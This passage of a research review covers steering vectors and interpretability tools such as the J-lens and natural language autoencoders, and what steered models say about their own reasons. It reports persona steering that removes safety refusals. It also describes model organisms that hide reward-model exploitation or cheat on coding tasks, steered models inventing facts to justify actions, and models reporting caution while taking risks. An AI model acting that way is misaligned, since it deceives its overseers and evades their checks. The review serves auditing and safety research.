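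This makes the stated grounds of a steered refusal even less reliable as evidence, since they depend partly on which vector the researchers chose. A vector from incomplete requests might make the model represent a complete request as incomplete, or it might only trigger phrases used to ask for details. Joad and colleagues don't claim to settle which happens, and state that their interventions weren't designed to establish causal mediation. The second seems more likely, because they took the activations just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents refusal rather than harm. A version of the inversion task could test this by asking the steered model whether the request leaves out anything it needs.

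The similar refusal rates may have two causes. The team used a sparse autoencoder and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and more specialised features for particular styles and subjects. If every vector activates the core, that could explain why they all work alike, much as Cheng and colleagues' three refusal vectors acted through nearly the same connections. The choice of strength may also hide some differences, because refusal was approaching its maximum for every vector at the strengths reported. The vectors for non-safety refusals had reached that point slightly more gradually.

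### Personas and refusal

A vector with no obvious connection to harm can also change how often a model refuses requests. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona and measured refusals of 313 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. But more than half of the steered Llama model's outputs were degenerate, so part of the drop came from damage to the model.

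Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes a refusal but that the persona stops it from being expressed. Their evidence is that adding a refusal vector at an early layer did not restore refusals, while adding one at later layers restored some of them, up to 65.5% in Llama. They also removed the persona direction at various layers by setting the activations' projection onto it to zero, and compared this with removing a random direction.

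| Layer where they removed a direction | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona direction, layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction, layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona direction, layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Random direction, layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The result at layer 20 is the least informative, despite looking the most impressive. Zhong and Li added the persona vector at that layer, so removing the same direction there simply undoes the steering. The later layers are a better test. By the share formula, removing the direction at layer 22 reverses 88% of the effect in Llama, while removing it at layer 24 reverses only 50%. By layer 24, the network has evidently moved much of the vector's influence out of the persona direction.

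In Qwen, removal at layer 22 pushed refusals above their unsteered rate, which gives a share of 118%. A share above 100% is possible because removal deletes everything along the persona direction, including what was there before steering, which may have been reducing refusals slightly. Resetting the projection to its unsteered value, p₀, would avoid the problem.

The experiments show that the persona vector affects refusal late in the network, but Zhong and Li didn't measure whether the model's judgement of harm stays the same. The vector may also oppose refusal more directly than they suggest. They rule out simple cancellation because the vector's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But at −0.28, a vector of length 10 still moves an activation 2.8 units against refusal, which could matter if refused and answered requests normally lie only a few units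 apart. A more direct test of whether the persona changes the judgement would be to ask the steered model whether each request could cause harm, using both wordings of the question.

### Truth under a persona

Personas can also change what a model asserts about the world. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through a luminiferous aether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined whether the model represents such claims as true. They induced personas by prompting and training rather than steering, but they also had to separate a change in behaviour from a change in judgement.

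The researchers ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 characters from the past. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed in the aether but rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. A truth probe scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

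Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the model identify as the character 98.4% of the time, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. The researchers compared this with open character training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and then on descriptions of itself in that character. They also tested a model with emergent misalignment. To see how firmly each model held a claim, they presented the claim as something the model had already said, then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

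| Training | Rise in truth score | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model fine-tuned as Darwin confidently asserted that the aether exists. When told that many experts disagreed, it stayed in character but gave up the claim, replying that it was no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. The misaligned model repeated its false claims more often. It also defended them more readily than ordinary true statements, so general stubbornness doesn't fully explain the difference.

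The misaligned model's row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its truth score comes from statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while its two behavioural rates cover 13 groups of statements, some of them neutral. Still, open character training made the model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but raised the truth score less than half as much. An auditor who only challenged the models' claims would have missed that difference.

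Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure how plausible or coherent a statement seems instead of whether the model represents it as true. Training can also move the truth direction. In Llama, the direction after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original. The team therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model and checked that the original probe showed rises at least as large for the misaligned ones. A mediation test on a fine-tuned model needs a similar check, because it may otherwise hold the wrong direction fixed.

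These experiments test whether researchers can read a changed judgement, not whether that judgement produces the answers. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) tested whether it does. When models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families took on the persona of a European scholar in 1500, they called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also shifted towards "true" on those statements.

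Removing the truth directions reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. For a model that had gone from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would leave the rate at about 57%. If the models gave these answers because they had come to represent the statements as true, the removal should have eliminated most of the effect. A probe placed where the model generates its answer accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, although its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers. A probe can therefore track an answer closely while reading something that contributes little to it.

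Ghosh saw a larger shift in the probes under a prompted persona than one would expect from Sturgeon and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies used different probes, prompts and statements. Both conclude that a persona can change what a model asserts with little contribution from a change in how it represents truth. Ghosh is less certain of the mechanism than of the effect. The results cover only linear probes, so the models may represent truth in some other form that survives the removal. The models may also have two routes to the answer, as in the invented refusal example, so that removing one makes little difference.

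The model may have a reason for its answers even if they don't depend on truth. It may represent what a scholar in 1500 would have believed and answer accordingly. Like an actor, it would then have a reason to give the false answer without representing it as true. There is some evidence that the model has the necessary information. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish falsehoods that a character would accept from those the character would reject, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. The probe may partly detect how plausible a falsehood sounds, but it is an obvious candidate for the mediation test. If holding the probe's reading at its value without the persona made the scholar's answers modern again, the answers would depend on information about the character's beliefs. Changing the scholar's year from 1500 to 1900 should then change both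 the reading and the answers to match what people believed in 1900.

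## Reading a model's reasons from its activations

The persona experiments used probes to test whether truth explained the models' answers. An auditor who finds that it doesn't must guess what to probe for next. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two tools that turn an activation into words without anyone choosing a property first. The J-lens gives a ranked list of words, and the natural language autoencoder writes a description. Either can suggest a reason for an auditor to test.

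### The J-lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which words an activation disposes a model to say, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at that token and later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in a final activation moves for a small change in each number of the earlier one. It varies with the prompt, so the team averaged it over a thousand prompts and many pairs of positions:

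J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

The J-lens uses this average in place of all the remaining layers and then applies the model's normal output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activation, W_U is the matrix that scores next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the general tendency to say a word. Billa's method for choosing a steering layer applies W_U without J_ℓ, which works less well in earlier layers.

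For example, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" ranked near the top, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, a row of W_U J_ℓ, which the team calls its J-lens vector. The J-space consists of all points formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. Without that limit, the J-space would include almost any activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions. The J-space part of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and it had interpretable content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In the last few layers, the readings mostly give the next word of the output.

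### Information that is present but not used

To find out whether a word in the readings affects behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. They measure how much of each word's vector the activation contains and exchange the two amounts. With invented numbers, if an activation contains 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French", the swap is

h′ = h − 4·v_Spanish + 4·v_French

Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays as it was.

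The team made this swap while Sonnet 4.5 processed questions about a Spanish passage that never names its language. The model's answer for the language became "French", its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. Results were similar across eight passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all the tasks.

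The word's presence is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses it for the task. The model must use some other representation of Spanish to write it, and the swap did not change that representation. The J-space representation is broad by the third test for a represented rationale, since one change altered several answers that depend on the language, but it isn't the model's only information about the language.

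In a related experiment, the model had to continue text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, with no numbers in the readings. Numbers appeared only when it was asked how long a line was, and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change the line breaks.

### Holding the J-space fixed

A concept's whole representation is much larger than the vector for its name. To see which part matters, Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as working out which country a prompt describes before answering a question about that country. They made a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over other prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split the vector into its J-space part, which held about 10% to 15%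 of its variance, and the remainder. They swapped each part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector, and the table gives the share of questions on which the model then produced the answer that fits the new concept.

| What the team swapped | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the concepts' names | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
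| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the team reset the concept's J-space coordinates to their values from an unmodified run, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into the J-space. This is the mediation test from the previous section, with about 25 directions held fixed instead of one. If the success rate without any swap is close to zero, the share of the remainder's effect that passed through the J-space is (28 − 6)/28, or about 79%.

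A steering vector may act through the J-space even when it has little in common with any word's J-lens vector, because later layers can rebuild the concept there. We would miss this if we read only the vector.

The vector for "spider" might already contain some "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic invited, reports that its author replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts in that model, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the concept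 swap may change the answer directly for some questions in some models.

Failed swaps are harder to interpret. When the team replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were weak in the readings before the swap. According to the review, errors in the J-lens are likely to matter more for interventions than for reading, because a swap may remove only part of a concept and also adds any errors in the vector.

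### Signs of a hidden motive

Gurnee and colleagues also read the activations of two model organisms. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 words read from its activations, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in the list for a version without the hidden objective.

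The other organism cheats on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, its readings included "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were already common after it was trained on synthetic documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat widely. So the readings may partly reflect a topic from its training rather than an intention. They give an auditor good reason to investigate, but showing that the words contribute to the cheating would require removing them and checking whether the model cheats less.

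### Putting ethical principles into the J-space

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They ran the model on ten thousand tasks and cut each transcript off at a random turn.
2. They added a question that asked the model to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do.
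3. The model wrote an answer with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in front of it, the document that sets out how Claude should act.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the answer without them. Only the answer counted in training, so the model never practised better behaviour on the task itself.

The model was not asked to reflect in either test. In the first, it received transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, invented one, and now had to report its progress. In the second, it received a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive. A judge scored dishonesty from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more common in the readings after training, so the team removed the J-lens vectors for such words. They removed 176 vectors in the first test and 63 in the second.

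| Dishonesty score | Invented bug | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the words eliminated most of the benefit of training but didn't affect the original model, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. In the second, about three-quarters of the training's advantage survived removal. The trained model worsened from 0.05 to 0.23, a change equal to about half of the benefit, but the original model also worsened by 0.10, so the gap between them only narrowed from 0.33 to 0.25.

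The first result is among the clearest cases of a represented rationale so far, since the team could read the relevant representations and reverse the improvement by removing them. But the rationale may be quite general, because "ethical" and "honestly" would suit almost any situation, much as a constant steering vector does. Showing that the model is honest because this particular bug is fake would require changing how it represents the bug while leaving the ethical words in place.

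### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can't express "the user will be harmed if the bug is real". A natural language autoencoder can, because it writes sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two extra copies of the model under study, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a token, and the reconstructor sees only the description. They train together to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the original h, and the team reports the fraction of variance explained:

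FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The team's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer produced garbled text while the score rose, so the team first trained it on Claude's summaries of texts. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the two copies were probably not using a code hidden in the exact wording. Features from a sparse autoencoder mostly supported the descriptions. Claims were more often true when they recurred at neighbouring tokens or described a text's general theme.

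Most of these checks concern the text the model was reading, where a judge can look up the facts. To test a claim about the model's own processing, the team edited descriptions and steered with the result:

v = reconstruction of the edited description − reconstruction of the original

In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. The edit didn't specify an answer, so this is good evidence that the model's choice depended on what it represented about the reward. The case is fragile, though, because small changes to the prompt altered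 the model's behaviour and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The descriptions have also helped in audits. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker, well before the reply. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more formal test, in which an AI auditor had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The cause was a hidden objective of pleasing reward models. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3% with other tools. The choice of layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the network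 described the odd habits but not the motive behind them.

### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be accurate enough to identify an activation and still explain it badly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark would lead to exactly one book even if its subject code were wrong.

The blog post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B from ordinary summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The second reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, scoring 0.68 against 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims didn't fit the text. Even for the first, only 7.6% of claims fitted the text at the end of training, down from 21% at the start.

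Both autoencoders usually got the last token right, which may have been enough to produce most of the reconstruction. The model was also small and old, with little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better. According to the post, its accuracy was 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for details. An auditor who reads that a model "suspects a safety test" should still treat the claim as a lead to check, especially if it appears at only one token.

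In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by changing each to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. In a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often missed information that Dingeto knew was there. In small artificial models, false wording sometimes became a private code that the reconstructor had learned to use. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored that wording, which makes it a good way to detect such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their much larger autoencoders.

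Better training can reduce the errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) limited the growth of false claims by having descriptions predict a range of possible activations instead of one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims briefly at the end of training, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate about the text.

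Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions were accurate about the causes of the model's answers, not just about the text. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the description whether the mark had caused the error. Performance rose in the first 100 steps of training, but neither further training nor the improved method clearly raised it after that. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. If so, a description of a single activation can't replace the experiment of changing the prompt.

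### Reading a steered model

The simplest way to apply these tools to steering is to read the steering vector itself. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this for persona directions. It rebuilds each direction from a few J-lens vectors and ranks all tokens by how well their vectors match it. Like the readings of the automated-grader vector, these readings show which words a vector promotes on average, but not what the model does with that vector on a given prompt.

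Reading the activations of the steered model comes closer to that, but the vector gets in the way. Apart from the rescaling step, the J-lens is linear:

J_ℓ(h + c·v) = J_ℓ h + c·J_ℓ v

The second term is the same for every prompt. If a vector promotes "dangerous", that word will rise in the readings for a nerve agent and for yoga alike, and its presence isn't evidence that the model has judged either request. Subtracting c·v removes this term at the layer where the steering happens, but attention heads and MLPs pass on altered copies of the vector to later layers. A comparison across prompts deals with more of the problem:

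prompt-specific change = change on this prompt − average change on unrelated prompts

In a hypothetical example, steering raises the score for "dangerous" by 3.0 on a request for a nerve agent and by 2.9 on unrelated prompts. It raises the score for "poison" by 2.4 on the request and by 0.2 on the unrelated prompts. Nearly all of the rise for "dangerous" comes from the vector, while most of the rise for "poison" depends on the request, so "poison" is the better candidate for a reason.

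The next step would be to swap "poison" for "fertiliser" while the steering continues. If the model stops refusing, the refusal depended on information about the product. This test works even if the reading for "poison" was just as strong without steering. The vector may only have made later layers rely more on "poison", in which case the readings would hardly change and only the swap would reveal the reason.

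Existing studies of steered models don't quite do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from the idea that it was being tested, at a strength of 0.1 times the typical activation size. On all six evaluations, the verbalizer's descriptions of the activations mentioned testing more often when the model was steered towards the idea and less often when it was steered away, even where the model's replies never mentioned it. But the team added vectors at every layer, so the activations it described already contained the concept of testing. Their experiment with more realistic prompts avoids this problem because it adds no vector. Mentions of testing fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were within noise.

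Bazzani and Mossing injected vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. The ordinary autoencoder named the concept more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24, the layer it was trained on. This would be expected if it mostly reads the injected vector, which is easiest to recognise before later layers transform it. Rewarding true claims about the text made the autoencoder less sensitive to the injected concepts. Because an injected concept isn't in the text, this reward may train the verbalizer to omit it, even though an auditor of a steered model would want it reported.

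Researchers can also turn a description into a vector. *VERS* (2026) does this for reasoning models that check their work too often, by editing descriptions of the moments just before a check. With one fixed vector, the models used 30% to 35% fewer tokens on 400 mathematics questions, but their accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. A vector made this way starts with an exact written meaning, but the loss of accuracy suggests that this one also suppressed some checks the models needed.

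### What the readings can miss

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The list of tokens also doesn't show how concepts relate. "User", "harm" and "prevent" could come from a plan to protect the user or from a worry that the user will prevent something harmful. According to the review, the J-lens is likely to produce both false alarms and omissions, and is recommended mainly for generating hypotheses.

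Practised behaviour is a more serious problem, because it may not involve the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, not counting those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice exams and sentiment judgements. They warn that a harmful behaviour could also become automatic if training reinforces it enough.

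Refusal may well be automatic in this sense, since chat models do it so often. If a steered model still refused after an auditor removed its J-space, the refusals could depend on a representation of harm elsewhere, just as the model in the swap experiment kept writing Spanish. The auditor would then have to hold fixed a harmfulness direction, like the one Zhao and colleagues found, while steering.

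## What steered models say about their own reasons

The easiest way to find out why a model did something is to read its written reasoning or ask it, since neither requires access to its activations. Steering lets researchers check the answer. If the model decides differently with the added vector than without it, they know at least part of the cause. They can then compare that cause with the model's account.

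### Inventing a case for a tool call

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tests the common assumption that a model's chain of thought produces its actions. It examines how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, on two benchmarks. When2Call includes requests where the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that no tool will do. The team assembled the other benchmark from a collection called BFCL, mixing simple tool requests with ones that the available tools don't fit.

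A linear probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool, scoring above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because the probe may be detecting that a tool fits the request, which the model then uses in its reasoning. For example, if a user asks about the weather and a weather tool is available, anyone could predict the call.

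To test whether these early activations influence the decision, the team computed a difference-of-means vector between cases that ended in a tool call and the rest. They added or subtracted this vector while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. The table shows the share of decisions that flipped at the greatest steering strength, with 100 new examples for each entry.

| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
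|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. In one example, a user asks Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play songs. When steered towards calling a tool, it still notes that the tool doesn't match the request, but reasons that the user must have that tool in mind and sets the volume to 100.

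Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and put it in one of six categories, including one for no meaningful difference. The table pools results from both steered models and both benchmarks, and counts the flipped decisions on which the judges agreed.

| Change in the reasoning | Calls induced | Calls prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts, settings or user wishes | 108 | 4 |
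| Admits an obstacle, then dismisses it | 48 | 0 |
| Hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavers between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argues fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

Steered models therefore often make things up when steering induces a call, but rarely when it prevents one. The task probably explains much of this difference. A call that the request doesn't justify is hard to defend without saying something false, but a model can argue against a good call just by raising doubts. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered Qwen questioned whether it also needed to name the state, wrote nearly three times as much as before, and asked the user for more details.

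Esakkiraja and colleagues treat the reasoning in these cases as a justification after the fact, but one of their own results complicates that. With reasoning switched off, the vector induced calls in Qwen only 29% of the time on When2Call and 27% on BFCL, about half as often as with reasoning on. If the reasoning only justified a decision the model had already made, removing it should have made little difference. The invented support may be part of how the vector works, with the model first writing that the user wants the volume changed and then acting on what it wrote. However, a longer response also gives the vector more tokens to act on, which could produce the same gap. A simple way to help decide between these explanations would be to give the steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model and see whether it makes the call.

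### Three ways to defend a wrong answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did a similar experiment with yes-or-no questions. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks: spotting anachronisms, solving simple logic problems, judging social behaviour and judging whether statements about sports are plausible.

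These models often gave the same answer without their written reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with subtly wrong reasoning changed the answers to the anachronism questions 52% to 78% of the time. So a model may have an answer before it starts to reason and still change it if the written reasoning supports a different one.

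The team then made a vector from the difference between the activations just before the reasoning in cases that ended in "yes" and those in cases that ended in "no". Adding this vector at every token the model wrote flipped correct answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length. The random vectors also had a sizeable effect, and their flip rates tended to level off near 50%, as expected from a model that is guessing.

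A judge model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the resulting wrong answers by whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them.

| Type | Premises | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Follows | Says that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, to support a "yes" on a sports question |
| Non-entailment | True | Doesn't follow | Says that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejects the statement that limes are the cheapest |
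| Hallucination | At least one false | Doesn't follow | Misstates what two clues reveal about a row of birds, then rejects a correct statement about the wren for no clear reason |

The Messi example is the most striking, but it isn't typical. In a random sample of 200 responses, each classified twice, the judge's first pass labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and five as sound. Those five labels must be mistakes, since every answer was wrong. The judge gave the same label both times for 81.5% of the responses. Hallucination also became more common at greater steering strengths. Many of these responses therefore look more like the output of a damaged model than a clever defence of a false answer.

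Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment is evidence against one explanation of the flips, in which steering changes the reasoning and the reasoning changes the answer. When the model writes that limes are the cheapest and then denies it, the written reasoning can't have led to that answer. That seems right, but as the team acknowledges, the vector was also active while the model wrote its final answer and may have pushed it directly towards "no". Switching the vector off just before the answer would separate the two explanations.

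It also matters what the vector represents. For anachronisms, the words it promotes include "impossible", and Cox and colleagues suggest that it represents a general concept such as implausibility rather than a particular answer. If so, the steered model may have a represented reason for its answer, namely that the sentence about Messi is plausible. The false claim that Messi plays basketball would then not be the model's reason. An auditor could ask the steered model, in a separate conversation, which sport Messi plays. If it answers "football", it probably invented the premise to justify its earlier answer. If it answers "basketball", that would suggest the vector had changed something broader.

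Steering GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, flipped hardly any more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms, where the probe worked well. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason depend more on what they write, but Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B are also reasoning models, and steering often flipped their answers. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, needs a different steering technique. So the failure may have more to do with the method than with reasoning.

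### Emotions as causes

A model's text may leave out a cause that isn't an argument, such as an internal representation of an emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the model could have without feeling anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises the paper as finding that the model tracks the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and that steering these representations changes both the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves.

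An emotion vector could make a model cheat more often by giving it a reason to cheat, such as the consequences of failing, or by making it careless. If the model writes that reason down, a monitor that reads only the text might identify the cause. If the vector makes the model careless, there may be no reason to write down, and a calm, methodical transcript would be poor evidence that the emotion played no part. Researchers can test how much a monitor can learn from the text by giving it transcripts of cheating produced with and without the vector and measuring how often it tells them apart.

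### Saying one thing and doing another

An auditor can ask a model to describe itself instead of reading its reasoning. Kocielnik and colleagues tested how well such self-descriptions track behaviour by steering four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from risk. They measured behaviour with two games in which turning over another card or pumping a balloon again increases both the possible reward and the chance of losing it. The models also answered a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks.

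They built vectors in nine ways. Two used instructions for the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Two used the model's own choices in the game, with no description of risk at all. Three used descriptions of risk-taking people, and two used Big Five personality profiles that never mention risk. To score a vector, they compared the results of adding and subtracting it:

effect = (result with +v − result with −v) / (standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors)

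Results had to lie more than 3.5 of these units from the average for random vectors to count. The table gives the medians.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Models steered with vectors from the two kinds of description said they were bolder but played exactly as before. The vectors passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of 40 tests of behaviour, and steering more strongly didn't improve the results.

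Only the instructions changed both. After the team removed 12 directions for things such as large quantities, task wording and response format from the vectors, the instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour and no longer passed the threshold at any strength. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect. Telling a model to flip as many cards as possible seems to have made it favour large numbers more than risk.

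However, those choice vectors are less general than the table suggests, because they kept only 7% of their effect when the team tried them on the other game. If a model turns over more cards but doesn't pump the balloon further, it would be accurate for it not to call itself a risk-taker. The small effect on self-report is therefore weak evidence that the model misdescribes itself. It would be fairer to ask the model how many cards it would turn over in such a game.

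Training a steering vector can link a model's behaviour more closely to its description of itself, as it did with Wang and colleagues' vector for risky choices. They trained the vector on a range of scenarios instead of one game, which may be why it also changed how the model described itself.

Because the directions for behaviour and self-report are nearly perpendicular, Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them at will:

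v = (1 − β)·B + s·β·S, rescaled to length 1

Here B is a vector that changes behaviour, S is one that changes self-report, β sets the balance between them, and s is +1 or −1. With s = +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and the rate was at least 69% in every model. A model can therefore report more caution while taking more risks. Causing this mismatch deliberately requires access to the activations, but nothing in these models reliably prevents it, which matters to an auditor who relies on a questionnaire.

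### Noticing an injected concept

The questionnaires included no question about whether anything was influencing the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can detect such an influence by using concept injection, which adds a vector for a known concept and asks the model about its own internal state. Sometimes a model reports an intrusion and correctly names the concept, although the text does not mention it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best. *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*, a news report on the study, gives their best rate as 20%. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

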